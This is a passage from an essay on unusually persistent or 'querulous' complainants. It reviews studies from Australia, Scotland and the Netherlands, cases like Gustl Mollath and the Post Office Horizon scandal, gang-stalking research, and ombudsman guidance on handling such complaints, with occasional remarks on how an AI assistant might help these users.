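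Lester and colleagues admit that they may have found no difference because of "our dependence on the second-hand, and potentially partial, impressions of the professionals". They add that the complainants' own accounts of those first contacts might have differed. Staff were judging how another organisation had treated someone they often tried to avoid, and they may have been inclined to excuse that treatment.

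An assistant should therefore find it quite believable when a user says the first reply was late or dismissive. It can ask to see that reply and note the dates.

### Nobody checked who was right

The *British Journal of Psychiatry* published the study and, in the same year, a critical letter titled *In defence of complainants* (Pal, 2004). Pal pointed out that nobody had put the complaints through independent legal scrutiny, so readers could not know whether they had merit. Pal also argued that the many letters and calls might be a normal reaction to offices that are slow, lose correspondence and ignore awkward questions.

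Mullen (2004) replied for the researchers in *Author's reply* that ombudsman staff, many of them legally trained, had selected the cases. He added that ombudsman offices exist to help complainants, and that the study had examined the organisations' responses as the most likely trigger for persistence. He also thought Pal's view of what is normal was generous if it included threats against officials and their families.

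Mullen is right that the researchers asked about delay, hostility and denial, which Pal overlooks in the letter. His claim that they "scrupulously avoided" the term querulous paranoia is less convincing, since it appears in the first sentence of their abstract. He also doesn't answer the point about whether the complaints had merit. Legal training may help staff choose cases sensibly, but it is no substitute for a finding on each complaint, and the questionnaire results concern losses and handling. The study therefore can't show whether persistent complainants are right less often than ordinary ones. Some of the 52 persistent complainants may have had sound complaints and shown the effects of pursuing them for three years without success.

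Others who use the study can easily overlook this limit. Wheeler writes that the researchers associated the behaviour with querulousness, "a psychiatric diagnosis". They did argue that their persistent group overlapped with the querulous patients described in the old textbooks, but they diagnosed nobody, and they list their inability to examine complainants' states of mind as a limitation.

### What happens when the signs become a screening test

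Lester and colleagues believed that the oddities of style were usually present from the start and could serve as an early warning. They also said that spotting people early would be "worse than useless" without an effective way to help them, since it would only stigmatise them. Most of the people a complaint office flagged would also turn out not to be persistent complainants.

In the study, misuse of legal terms was one of the most distinctive signs of unusually persistent complainants, found in 42% of them and 2% of the others. If an office had 10,000 complainants and 50 of them (0.5%) were unusually persistent, at those rates the sign would correctly flag 21 people and wrongly flag 199. Just under 10% of the 220 flags would be correct, and the office would miss 29 of the 50 persistent complainants.

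Even that estimate may be optimistic, because the 2% rate comes from one person among 44 controls. If that person had used legal terms properly, the sign would have appeared to produce no false flags. If one more control had misused them, there would be about 450 false flags, and fewer than 5% of flags would be correct. One person in 44 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 12%, which would mean about 1,200 false flags and fewer than 2% correct. The typographical signs do no better. Flagging people who use three or more kinds of emphasis would correctly identify about 29 people and wrongly flag nearly 1,100.

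The result also depends on how common such complainants are. The Australian agencies' estimates were below 1%, but a Scottish study gives a range of 1 to 5%. At 5%, flagging people who misuse legal terms would produce 210 correct flags and 190 false ones, so slightly more than half would be right. Ahpra's *Vexatious notifications* puts vexatious complaints about Australian health practitioners at under 1% of those received, but by this it means complaints without substance made to cause distress, which is different from persistence. The research that Ahpra commissioned also found that people failing to report concerns was a greater risk than truly vexatious complaints. An office that treats 199 ordinary people as suspect could discourage more people from reporting.

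Someone who has fought an insurer for three years is clearly persistent, so an assistant doesn't need to look for signs of persistence such as capital letters. A sign that separates sound claims from unsound ones would be more useful, but neither this study nor the Scottish one tested for that. The old signs may also be losing what value they had, now that AI tools can fill anyone's letter with legal language.

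### The Scottish police study

*Unusually Persistent Complainants against the Police in Scotland*, by Skilling, Øfstegaard and colleagues, dates from about 2011 and is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers worked for the commissioner who reviews how Scottish police forces handle complaints, and they compared three groups of 20 people. The first group contained every complainant the commissioner's staff considered querulous. The second contained people who had also asked the commissioner for a review but whose cases had closed without trouble. The third contained people whose complaints one force, Grampian Police, had resolved itself.

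The raters worked from case files, which is better than asking staff for their impressions, but they knew who was in which group. They also separated each person's actions before the police acknowledged the complaint from those afterwards. The counts below are out of 20.

| Sign | Querulous group, before acknowledgement | Querulous group, afterwards | Review group, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively dramatic or emotional language | 12 | 20 | 1 |
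| Excessive or irrelevant information | 11 | 18 | 0 |
| Alleged that several agencies were conspiring | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Three or more kinds of emphasis in one letter | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Misused legal or medical terms | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Refused to accept the decision | n/a | 19 | 20 |
| Asked for a review | n/a | 19 | 19 |

At the start, only one of the 20 querulous complainants misused legal or medical terms. If that rate held more widely, screening first letters for this sign would find two or three of the 50 people in the example above, not 21. The underlining and capitals also appeared mostly later. Skilling and colleagues contrast this with the Australian findings, but both findings may be right. The Australian offices met people whose first complaint had already failed, while the Scottish raters looked at letters written before the police had replied. The odd style may develop between those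 two stages. That would fit equally well with Pal's view that bureaucracy produces some of the behaviour and with a worsening mental disorder.

The last two rows are evidence against treating refusal to accept a decision as a symptom. Everyone in the review group rejected the police decision and nearly all asked for a review, but their cases then ended normally. The querulous group differed in that 18 of its 20 members questioned the integrity or competence of the person handling the complaint, which nobody in the other groups did. Its members also made an average of about 110 contacts each over the first complaint, compared with 8.5 in the review group and 2.8 among the Grampian controls.

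Some of the Australian results did not reappear. Five of the querulous complainants eventually sought vindication, retribution or revenge, compared with three in the review group and one control. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 20 people in each group, that is weak evidence that no real difference exists. More ordinary complainants (eight) than querulous ones (two) appealed to morals, justice or the public interest in their first letters, though the querulous complainants began to do so later. Threats were also much rarer than in Australia. Two people made veiled threats against others and one made an explicit threat.

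The Scottish police took an average of 20.6 days to acknowledge a querulous complaint and 5.9 days to acknowledge a control. Skilling and colleagues call the difference significant, although it misses the stricter threshold they had set to allow for multiple comparisons. They suggest that the letters may have been unclear, or that staff may have been avoiding a difficult person or using the delay as punishment. Police forces corrected unrealistic expectations in only five of the 19 querulous cases where this applied, and the commissioner's office did so in 10 of 18. An assistant could explain at any stage what a complaint body can't do, which these people often seem not to have heard.

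Skilling and colleagues conclude that agencies are highly unlikely to make someone querulous who was not already vulnerable. They base this partly on how long people waited before complaining, which averaged 284 days in the querulous group and 32 in the controls. They interpret the longer wait as a sign that the grievance developed slowly. But the review group waited 152 days, which was not significantly different from the querulous group's wait. Files that begin with the complaint are also weak evidence of what the person was like beforehand.

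No later study appears to have repeated either comparison with raters who did not know the groups, or with an independent check on merits.

### How often serial complainants win

Dutch disciplinary tribunals do rule on merits, and their decisions are public. *Complaints against health professionals regarding patients’ suicidal thoughts and behaviours* (Janssen, Snijders and colleagues, 2025) analysed 108 cases from 2010 to 2021, including 37 appeals. One case can contain several complaints. Ten people, whom the researchers called serial litigants, had each brought two or more cases. They were 11% of complainants and made 74 complaints, 29% of the total. The tribunals upheld seven of the 74, about 10%.

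The right comparison for this is less clear. Janssen and colleagues give an average of 24%, or 43 complaints upheld. This average probably leaves out the serial litigants, because 43 is 24% of the 181 first-instance complaints that remain after removing their 74, but only 17% of all 255. Elsewhere, Janssen and colleagues write that tribunals upheld 29% of complaints at first instance. On any of these figures, the serial litigants did worse than average, perhaps by half or more.

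That is some reason to be more sceptical of a claim from someone who has brought several, but the evidence is thin. The seven successes came from at most seven people. All the cases concerned patients' suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and many of the complainants were bereaved relatives. Dutch tribunals can discipline a professional but can't award compensation, so their cases may differ from a dispute with an insurer. A tribunal may also clear a doctor of misconduct even though something went wrong. And two cases is a low threshold for persistence, given that persistent complainants in the Australian study pursued their complaints for an average of three years.

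Being on one institution's list doesn't even predict being on another's. In December 2013, the New South Wales Supreme Court's public register of vexatious litigants had 25 people on it. Wheeler reports that 20 of them had also complained to the state's ombudsman, 182 times in total. The ombudsman had told ten of the 20 that it would file further letters on the same issues without replying, but only one of the 25 was on its list of people with restricted access.

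The Dutch figures are still the only ones here on how often repeat complainants turned out to be right. An assistant that assumed the worst of those ten people would usually have been correct, but it would also have helped suppress seven complaints that a tribunal upheld.

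## Complainants who were dismissed and proved right

The Dutch tribunals upheld seven complaints by people who had complained before. Individual histories can show how a sound claim comes to look unsound, which figures like these don't. In the best documented of these histories, the decisive evidence existed for years before anyone in authority looked at it.

### Two men committed over tax allegations

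In 1977 a Finnish television salesman told the police and the tax authorities that his employer and a major television manufacturer were engaged in large-scale tax evasion and selling on the black market. They did not believe him, so he tried to publicise the allegations. The authorities then detained him and committed him for compulsory treatment with a diagnosis of querulous paranoia. The allegations later proved entirely true. Mullen and Lester retell the case from a 1980 publication by Stålström, but their short summary does not say how they were proved.

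The case of Gustl Mollath, from Nuremberg, is much better documented. His wife looked after private clients at HypoVereinsbank, a large German bank. From 2003 he told prosecutors, judges and politicians that bank staff were moving clients' money to Switzerland and helping them evade tax. By then the marriage had broken down, and his wife had accused him of beating and choking her. In August 2006 a Nuremberg court found that he had attacked her and had later slashed the tyres of people connected with her or with the proceedings. It acquitted him because he might not have been responsible for his actions, and sent him to a psychiatric hospital.

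In *2 BvR 371/12* (2013), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court summarised why the Nuremberg judges considered him deluded. They said that, whether or not the transfers had happened, it was delusional of him to connect almost everyone he dealt with to the scandal.

The bank's auditors had already investigated the complainant's claims and finished an internal report in March 2003. Kow, writing in the weekly *Jungle World*, quotes their conclusion that all of the checkable claims had proved accurate. Kow adds that these included transfers to Switzerland and commissions paid to staff, among them the complainant's wife, and that neither was a crime in itself.

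The Bayerischer Landtag's *Schlussbericht des Untersuchungsausschusses* (2013), the final report of a committee of inquiry in the Bavarian parliament, traces how officials missed the audit. In September 2003, Mollath gave a court a 106-page file that included a letter from the bank telling him it had called in its auditors. The tax investigator who handled his complaint in 2004 did not have the file and did not ask for it, which the inquiry committee's majority thought defensible. A prosecutor went through the file and saw no grounds for an investigation. In May 2004, a parliamentary committee unanimously dismissed his petition, probably in part because its members thought it stemmed from a marital quarrel.

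Press coverage led prosecutors to obtain the bank's internal audit. In November 2011 the bank confirmed to a Nuremberg newspaper that Mollath's letters had prompted the audit and that it had dismissed several employees. Prosecutors considered asking for the audit but decided that breaches of bank rules were not enough reason to do so. A month later the bank told a television programme that Mollath's former wife was among those who had broken the rules. The prosecutors asked for the audit the next day and had it by the end of the month. They found nothing in it that they could prosecute but passed it to the tax office, where it contributed to investigations in 2012.

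Mollath was released from hospital for a reason other than his complaint. In August 2013 a higher court ordered a retrial because the medical certificate recording his wife's injuries was not legally a genuine document. Later that month Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the lower courts had not properly justified their 2011 decisions to keep him in hospital. An expert had written that he could not reliably quantify the risk of new offences, then told the hearing that the risk was very high, and the lower court had adopted the second opinion without addressing the first. The Constitutional Court did not decide whether Mollath was ill. The retrial court acquitted him again in 2014, although it found that he had attacked his wife in 2001.

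He was right about the transfers, but not necessarily about everything else. The inquiry's majority rejected his claim of a scandal worth billions and found no conspiracy against him, though four opposition members wrote a dissenting report. The political monthly Blätter argued that he was a whistleblower whose allegations the authorities should have investigated before calling them delusional. Kow found his letters rather confused, with traces of conspiracy theory. I don't think these two views conflict, and an assistant reading such letters would have to keep both in mind.

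### The Martha Mitchell effect

The "Martha Mitchell effect" is the mistaking of a true but improbable report for a delusion. The psychologist Brendan Maher named it after Martha Mitchell, whose husband was running Richard Nixon's re-election campaign in 1972 when she told reporters about wrongdoing by Nixon's people. They responded by spreading claims that she drank and was unstable. The Watergate investigations later confirmed much of what she had said.

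Clinicians can easily make this mistake because they seldom have the means to check a patient's story. They judge it by how likely it sounds, and a story about a secret sounds unlikely when the people keeping the secret deny it. The Finnish case fits this pattern closely.

Mollath's case fits less well. He argued in his constitutional complaint that nobody could call his beliefs a delusion until someone had checked whether they were true. The Nuremberg court answered that the delusion lay in how far his accusations had spread. That position is reasonable, since a person can be right about an event and deluded about who is behind it. But the two questions are connected. If the bank's staff had been moving money, a man who kept reporting it and getting nowhere had some reason to wonder whether officials were protecting them. He may still have been wrong about those officials, but his suspicion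 would have looked less strange to someone who had read the audit.

A diagnosis also changes how people interpret later behaviour. In 2011 the hospital reported that Mollath saw himself as a victim, held on to his "conspiracy theories", refused medication and would not work through offences he denied. A deluded man and a sane man telling the truth might both behave this way. The BVerfG did not think such conduct was enough to show that he was likely to reoffend.

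Complaints from people who are already psychiatric patients raise the same problem. *The role of Mental Health Care Act status in dignity-related complaints* (Raphalalani, Becker and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 120 complaints by inpatients at a South African hospital. It warns that staff may disregard a valid complaint because the person might be psychotic. Only a few of the complaints clearly came from psychosis, and an earlier study it cites put the figure at 4%. But the review itself left out complaints that seemed psychotic, which shows how hard the warning is to follow. One patient, who had schizophrenia, complained almost every week that staff and patients were persecuting her and taking her money. She also believed that she was the president and paid the staff's salaries, but someone could still have been taking her money.

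### Subpostmasters and activists

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting, after a computer system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Many said the computer was wrong. The Post Office insisted Horizon was reliable, and courts generally presume that a computer is working properly unless someone produces evidence that it isn't. The accused could not produce that evidence because the error logs belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. Many also recalled the helpline telling them nobody else was having trouble.

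The subpostmasters began to win after they found one another and 555 of them sued together. Their lawsuit forced the disclosure of technical records, and former Fujitsu staff testified. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

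Each subpostmaster claimed only that the figures on one screen were wrong. Left-wing and environmental activists in Britain had a suspicion that sounded much wilder. They suspected that police officers were living among them for years under false names and sometimes sleeping with them. Police would neither confirm nor deny this, so activists got the same reply whether they were right or wrong.

The activists got their proof from ordinary documents. Helen Steel searched for her partner after he disappeared in 1992 and discovered that he had been using the name of a dead child. In 2010 another woman found a passport in her partner's real name, and her friends worked out that he was Mark Kennedy, a police officer. In 2015 the Metropolitan Police apologised to seven women and the government set up a public inquiry.

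An assistant could not have settled any of these cases from the complainant's account, but it could have suggested looking for other subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls, or for a birth certificate. The complainant could have learned something from either search, even if the suspicion was wrong.

### Tests for campaigners and whistleblowers

Some complaints take years because they are complicated and important, so persistence alone doesn't distinguish a querulous person from a campaigner. Mullen and Lester recognise this and suggest looking at how the person pursues the cause. The last column below applies their tests to Mollath.

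| | Campaigner | Querulous person | Mollath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Matters to a group; personal experience only informs it | A personal concern presented as one of great public importance | Tax evasion concerns everyone, but his wife was at the centre of his account |
| Other people | Works with and through them | Dismisses lawyers and advocates, then often complains about them | Wrote to officials himself; by March 2004 he was complaining about the prosecutor |
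| Aims | Limited, and clearly tied to the issue | Hard to connect with the issue | An investigation of the transfers, then accusations against almost everyone he dealt with |
| Settlement | Usually accepts some compromise and lets the authorities save face | Refuses to negotiate | The hospital called him barely capable of compromise, but he was there against his will |

He does badly on the tests, which describe how a person behaves and don't check whether his claims are true. An official who applied them in 2006 would probably have classed him as querulous, and might then have ignored a claim that the bank's own auditors had confirmed.

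Mullen and Lester say that whistleblowers are especially hard to distinguish from querulous people. Whistleblowers tend to be isolated, their accusations may look implausible to anyone without inside knowledge, and they may be just as rigid and self-righteous. They also collect new grievances, often because colleagues lie about them, typically by saying they are bitter over a lost job or promotion. So the spread of a grievance, one of the main warning signs of querulousness, can also result from retaliation. To tell which it is, you would often need to know whether the original accusation was true, which is what you were trying to find out.

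The tests seem more useful for ruling out querulousness than for identifying it. Someone who works with others, wants something specific and would settle for less is probably not querulous. The subpostmasters' group met all three criteria, and it settled its lawsuit in 2019. But a subpostmaster who insisted alone in 2003 that the computer was wrong would have had no group to work with and little to negotiate.

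Mullen and Lester's rule of giving possible campaigners the benefit of any doubt is about how to treat them and doesn't require believing them. Following it in 2004 would have meant asking the bank what its auditors had found. The inquiry's majority objected that the bank would certainly have refused a simple request for a confidential report. The majority may be right, since even in December 2011 a phone call failed and only a formal request worked. Still, the officials would have learned from a refusal that there was a report.

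An assistant can apply the rule with less effort than a prosecutor can. If a user's file mentions an audit, an inspection or an earlier complaint, the assistant can point to that page and help the user ask for the result, without taking a position on the rest of the file.

### Who might really be watching

People in long disputes often suspect they are being watched, and some kinds of monitoring are common. Employers log emails, keystrokes and locations on work devices. The staff handbook or the device's settings may mention this, and workers in Britain and the European Union can ask for the personal data their employer holds on them.

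A partner or former partner can follow someone through spyware, a shared account or a small tracker in a car. A good first check is the list of devices signed in to an account. Anyone who fears violence should be careful about removing what they find, because removing it can alert the other person and destroy evidence. It is safer to contact a domestic abuse service first, from a different device.

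Insurers sometimes hire investigators to film people who claim to be too ill or injured to work, so someone in a long dispute with a disability insurer may be right when they report a stranger filming them from a parked car. The footage often ends up in the claim file, which the person or a lawyer can request. In all three situations, an identifiable party has a motive and a limited budget, and the surveillance tends to leave traces.

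Complaints of coordinated stalking by strangers, which believers call gang-stalking, are different. According to *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)*, people who report it often believe that thousands of others are following them, but can seldom name a culprit or a clear motive. The harassment they describe consists largely of acts that are harmless on their own, such as a passer-by clearing their throat. Many think the aim is to make them look mentally ill, so an assistant that suggests they are ill may strengthen the belief.

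Lorraine Sheridan and David James compared reports of stalking by groups and by individuals in *Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)* (2015). People who considered themselves victims of stalking filled in an anonymous online questionnaire, and 1,040 of them met research definitions. Of these, 128 (12.3%) said that a group was stalking them. The researchers randomly selected 128 reports of stalking by individuals for comparison. They judged all the group reports likely to be delusional, compared with five (3.9%) of the individual ones. The people who reported group stalking also scored higher for depression and post-traumatic symptoms, and their work and social lives had suffered more.

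The finding that all 128 reports of group stalking were delusional is strong evidence that such reports are rarely accurate, but it is weaker than the figure suggests. The respondents selected themselves, and because they were anonymous the researchers could hardly have investigated their claims. The researchers also deliberately left the two groups unmatched, to avoid hiding real differences. *Haunted people syndrome revisited* (Lange, Houran and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses the data and gives average ages of 45.6 for the group-stalked and 38.5 for the others, with about the same share of women. One reason it gives for considering the group reports delusional is that these people generally can't identify a ringleader or produce evidence of who is responsible, but the women who lived with undercover officers couldn't do so for years either. Even if every judgement was correct, finding no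 genuine case among 128 is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

A later study makes it hard to believe that many were genuine. Sheridan, James and Roth (2020) were concerned that the questionnaire had forced people's experiences into categories taken from research on lone stalkers, so in *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)* they analysed 50 accounts from the internet without preset categories. Of these, 94% described being followed or watched, 80% a conspiracy by several agencies, and 40% mind control. One writer's list of those funding the stalking included the FBI, terrorist cells and insurance companies, which do watch claimants.

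In a third of the accounts, people described isolation and loneliness, and in 16% they expressed hatred or violent intentions, although Sheridan and colleagues think serious violence is rare. They estimate that 0.66% of women and 0.17% of men have the experience at some point. However, the inputs they give (12% of the 8% of women and 2% of men who report stalking) come to about 1% and 0.24%. Either way, the estimate rests on surveys that weren't designed to measure this. *Great article on 'gang stalking' in the New York Times*, a post by the specialists at Stalking Risk Profile, estimates that possibly a quarter of the queries through their contact form come from people with such beliefs. These people may well write to AI assistants too, since assistants answer at any hour.

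The same person can make both kinds of claim. A user might say that the insurer's investigator filmed them in March and that the neighbours have been signalling to the investigator since. An assistant can help the user request the claim file for March without accepting that the neighbours are signalling.

### Why nobody knows how often they are right

We know the names of Mollath and the subpostmasters because the evidence came out. People who were wrong for just as long seldom become famous. We also don't hear of people who were right but never found the document to prove it. Nobody can say how large either group is, so we can't conclude from these cases that persistent complainants are usually right, or even that they are right more often than officials think.

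Even in the Horizon cases, where hundreds of people made the same claim, it would be hard to calculate what share of them were right. The Court of Appeal heard 42 appeals in 2021 and allowed 39, but an official review body had already picked out most of them as strong. Parliament then quashed convictions in bulk without examining each one, and ministers accepted that this would clear some guilty people, so the number of quashed convictions can't be used as the number of innocent subpostmasters.

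The 2004 Australian comparison has a different problem: ombudsman staff chose who went in the persistent group. If an office wrongly closes a sound complaint and the person keeps writing, staff may put that person in the group because of the office's mistake, and they are poorly placed to notice it.

Anyone estimating how often dismissed complainants were right would also have to decide what counts as right. Mollath was right about the transfers but, according to the inquiry's majority, wrong about their scale and about a conspiracy. A single score for him would depend on which claim was chosen. Scoring each claim separately would be fairer, and would probably show that early claims are right more often than later ones, since these disputes often start with a real error.

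A researcher could test whether persistent complainants are right as often as ordinary ones. They would sample complaints from both groups among all those an ombudsman closed in a given year, then have outside investigators with full access to the records re-examine each claim without knowing which group it came from.

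## How ombudsmen handle complaints that will not end

Nobody knows how often persistent complainants are right, but complaint offices still have to deal with them. When someone rings for the fortieth time, a member of staff has to decide what to say, often without having worked on the original case. Ombudsmen have written a lot of advice on handling such calls, much of it from the New South Wales office.

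That office published a guide to "difficult complainants" in 1998. In 2006 the Australasian parliamentary ombudsmen began a joint project to replace it, and tried out the new approach for 12 months in 2007. The third edition of the resulting manual, from 2021, appears to be the current one. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Identifying and managing unreasonable complainant conduct* refers agencies to the manual for scripts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Managing Unreasonable Persistence*, last reviewed in April 2021, still cites the 2012 edition.

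### Why the manual addresses conduct

The NSW Ombudsman's *What is unreasonable conduct by a complainant?*, the first part of the manual, describes conduct as unreasonable when its kind or frequency causes serious problems of health, safety, resources or fairness for anyone involved, including the complainant and other people waiting for help.

The office gives practical reasons for avoiding judgements about the person. Most complaint staff can't diagnose anyone, and the few who could do so rarely see enough of the complainant. A word like "vexatious" on a file also influences the next colleague who opens it. If staff handle the behaviour and the complaint separately, they can tell someone to stop shouting and still check whether the department used the wrong records. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests a separate plan for each, and points out that a persistent person may be polite and a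 rude one may have a new and valid issue.

The manual does not follow this rule entirely. The early warning signs listed in the NSW Ombudsman's *Staff strategies for responding to unreasonable conduct* include the capital letters and legal jargon that would wrongly flag many ordinary people. They also include a history of mental health problems, repeated contact with politicians, and several requests for information about how an office handled the case. Gustl Mollath, who wrote to prosecutors, judges and politicians, would have shown at least one of these signs. The office warns that no single sign is decisive and tells staff not to act too soon, but the list still directs their attention to what sort of person is writing.

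The manual sorts conduct into five categories and matches a strategy to each.

| Category | Examples | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Rejecting a final decision, raising the same issue again, writing constantly | Say no |
| Demands | Insisting on an unattainable outcome, or on who must handle the case | Set limits |
| Lack of cooperation | Holding back relevant facts, sending disorganised papers, refusing to define the issue | Set conditions |
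| Arguments | Conspiracy theories without evidence, irrational readings of facts or law | Decline or discontinue |
| Behaviour | Extreme anger, threats, violence | Set limits on behaviour and follow safety procedures |

Choosing the wrong strategy could do harm. When someone sends a box of unsorted papers, the ombudsman may need to set a condition, such as having them list the issues first, if they can. Saying no would be a mistake, because nobody has looked at the complaint yet.

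Before staff call conduct unreasonable, they also have to consider whether the person has the health, language skills and money to do what the process requires, and whether the reaction is in proportion to the loss. If an office handled a complaint badly the first time, a demand to speak to a manager may be reasonable. In one of the manual's cases, a man began yelling when an ombudsman's officer told him the office would not investigate his complaint about a welfare agency. After a warning, he calmed down and went through his other disputes, including one with an energy company he had been calling 400 times a week. The officer explained how to raise each complaint constructively. When the man said he found complaint letters hard to write, the officer gave him contacts for community organisations that could help.

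### From the first call to the final letter

Mullen and Lester think complaint bodies are good at explaining what they can offer but almost never make clear what they can't, especially retribution and vindication. In 2006 they suggested that greater clarity at the outset "might be worth trying". The NSW Ombudsman's *Communication and unreasonable conduct* now has staff ask early on what the person hopes to achieve, then explain which outcomes are likely, which are not, and how long the process will take. Someone who expects an official to lose their job should hear straight away that this won't happen. Wheeler adds that querulous behaviour develops over time, so attempts to correct expectations are more likely to succeed early on.

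Next, staff define the issue by repeating the complaint back in a sentence or two, asking whether they have it right, and saying which parts the office can take up. In the case of the woman whose benefit stopped, an ombudsman might be able to examine whether the department used the wrong records, but could not prosecute the manager.

The office has to investigate the complaint properly, because every later refusal depends on that investigation. Staff should ask what evidence there is for a strange claim rather than dismiss it as a delusion. If a complaint mixes sound and unsound arguments, they should decline only the unsound part. When a caller believes the police are following them, the NSW Ombudsman suggests that staff acknowledge the worry, say the office can't help with it, and ask about the matter it can help with.

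The final letter should make sense to someone who knows nothing about the case. It sets out the complaint, what the office did and did not investigate, how it investigated, and the reasons for the decision. If the news is bad, staff may phone first so that the person can ask questions. The letter is partly meant to protect the office, which can show it to a minister or suggest that a journalist ask for it. It also helps anyone who advises the complainant later, including an AI assistant, which would otherwise have only the complainant's account of the refusal.

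The manual illustrates this approach with a woman whose parenting payment an agency had suspended and then cancelled. She later sought money the agency still owed her. Two tribunals upheld the agency's refusal because she had not asked for a review within 13 weeks, although one accepted that mail regularly went missing in her neighbourhood. Ombudsman staff helped her apply to a compensation scheme for defective administration and kept reminding her that they could not guarantee success. When the application failed, according to the NSW Ombudsman, she still felt there had been an injustice but understood the process well enough to accept the decision and put it behind her. The good result was that she could stop pursuing the complaint, even though she was probably right about the missing letters and didn't get the money. This is a single case, which the office chose to illustrate its method.

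A person who disagrees with the decision can ask for a review, and the manual recommends allowing only one. They must explain what the office got wrong or why the outcome is inappropriate, or provide new evidence. Another officer, usually more senior, then assesses the case afresh.

When the answer is still no after a review, the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to say so clearly, but also to invite the person back if they find new evidence or have an unrelated complaint. People often ask where they can go next. If there is nowhere, the NSW Ombudsman wants staff to tell them so rather than send them to another organisation just to get rid of them. This may be hard to do on the phone, but a pointless referral could waste another year of the complainant's time.

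### Limits on contact

If the letters continue, an office may limit whom the person can contact, what they can raise, and when and how they can get in touch. Under the NSW Ombudsman's *Managing Unreasonable Conduct by Complainants policy* (2025), which covers the office's own complainants, the office normally sends a written warning first. The letter imposing a restriction must explain why the conduct is a problem and how long the restriction will last, up to 12 months. A manager reviews the restriction every three months.

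The NSW Ombudsman's *Managing unreasonable conduct by complainants* (2022), a model policy for other organisations, suggests limits such as ten-minute phone calls or 15 pages per letter. The page limit applies only to people who can summarise but refuse to. An office may also tell a complainant that it will read and file further letters on a settled issue without replying. To the complainant this looks the same as being ignored, but staff who follow the policy still check each letter for anything new.

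Offices differ in how readily they restrict contact. The New Zealand Ombudsman wrote in February 2026 that it does not normally limit complainants' contact with staff, but does so in some cases.

In one of three cases the Commonwealth Ombudsman describes from its own work, the office had investigated a person's many complaints and told them in writing that it could do no more. The person kept ringing and asking for different staff in the hope of a different answer, and became threatening. The office blocked the calls for a short time, then assigned two officers as the person's only contacts. It regularly reviews whether the restriction is still appropriate.

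In another case the office caused part of the problem. After it had investigated and reviewed a complaint, staff often logged the person's later letters as new complaints, and each one led to another assessment and refusal. From the outside, it must have looked as though the office kept reopening the case and then changing its mind. Staff now put such letters on one central file and act only on those that raise something new.

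The third person kept asking the office to intervene after it had investigated what it could and carried out an internal review. A senior officer went back through every past complaint and recorded the issue, the outcome the person wanted, the evidence they relied on and the decision. The office then explained the result in a detailed letter. It recommends this kind of audit because people sometimes persist when nobody has answered part of their complaint. In this case the audit seems not to have changed the decision, and the office doesn't report whether the person stopped writing.

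### How conflict escalates, and what courts can do

Wheeler, a former deputy ombudsman in New South Wales, explains such disputes with a model that the Austrian social psychologist Friedrich Glasl developed in the late 1970s. It has nine levels in three stages.

| Stage | Levels | What the complainant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides can still win | 1–3 | Argues the facts, then relies on emotion and tactics, then objects to how the office is handling the complaint |
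| One side must lose | 4–6 | Attacks officials' character and recruits supporters, decides they are corrupt or evil, then makes threats |
| Both sides lose | 7–9 | Treats harm to the other side as a gain, goes after its allies, and accepts personal ruin as the price |

From the fourth level on, winning matters more than the original issue. Wheeler thinks a competent complaint handler should not even reach the first level, and that no handler should go beyond it.

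The model fits the man with the mortgage fairly well, but it can mislead. Wheeler acknowledges that people don't always move through the levels in order. He also attributes almost all the behaviour to the complainant, although Glasl seems to assume that both parties escalate together. An office that stops replying and blocks someone's email is acting unilaterally too. People with sound complaints also do some of the things on the list, such as looking for supporters, objecting to investigators and going to the press. A person's level is therefore weak evidence of whether they are right. The model may still help an assistant notice that a conversation has moved from the stopped benefit to the officials' characters, and steer it back.

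Judges have fewer options than complaint staff, because someone who starts a case is exercising a legal right. Wheeler suggests ten strategies for judges. The most useful for an assistant is to explain in plain language what the litigant must prove and what evidence would prove it, without attacking the belief behind the claim. For example, a judge can explain to a litigant who is certain that an official lied that the court needs a document or a witness.

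His other suggestions are tougher. He says courts should dismiss claims with no legal basis early and enforce deadlines strictly, since more time usually brings more confusion. He also recommends considering a person's record of failed cases when ordering them to pay costs. Wheeler followed several repeat litigants in one tribunal and found that their names often disappeared from its lists after a costs order. This doesn't show that their grievances had eased, since they may have run out of money. The threat of costs could also stop people with good cases.

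Wheeler wants the law to focus on conduct as well. He criticised the 2008 New South Wales statute on vexatious proceedings because it made courts judge a litigant's motives. Parliament amended it in 2018, and courts can now consider whether proceedings harass people or cause unreasonable delay, whatever the litigant intended. He thinks this is a big improvement, but that English civil restraint orders, which depend on how many of a litigant's claims had no merit at all, also deserve serious consideration.

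### One handler or a team

Ombudsmen and psychiatrists disagree about who should deal with someone who won't stop complaining. The NSW Ombudsman may assign a single contact to a person who goes from officer to officer, with a second for when the first is away. According to its model policy, this keeps the answers consistent and may reduce misunderstandings and manipulation. Because the officer may burn out, the policy also requires regular support from a supervisor and a review every six months.

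Mullen and Lester think one experienced handler is enough for people who are awkward or over-emotional, but not for those inclined to become querulous, unless perhaps the handler is the head of the agency. They would have a small group of trained staff manage the case together, mainly to keep the person's hopes and frustrations from settling on any one of them. Ideally, they would let the person return occasionally after the case closes to discuss outstanding issues, which is gentler than reading and filing the person's letters.

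They add that most such complainants won't be surprised to hear that their case needs a group of experts. That may make the arrangement easier to accept, but it could also confirm an inflated idea of the case's importance. The NSW Ombudsman warns against referring people to managers whenever they demand it, for much the same reason. Wheeler wants courts to share a litigant's cases among several judges, but his reason is fairness to the judges, since any judge who rules against the litigant will probably face a complaint.

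Those who favour a single contact want to stop a person from collecting conflicting answers, while those who favour a team want to stop the person from depending on one individual. The Commonwealth's use of two officers is a compromise. A small team with a shared file and an agreed position would probably deal with both problems best, if the office can afford it, but nobody seems to have compared these arrangements.

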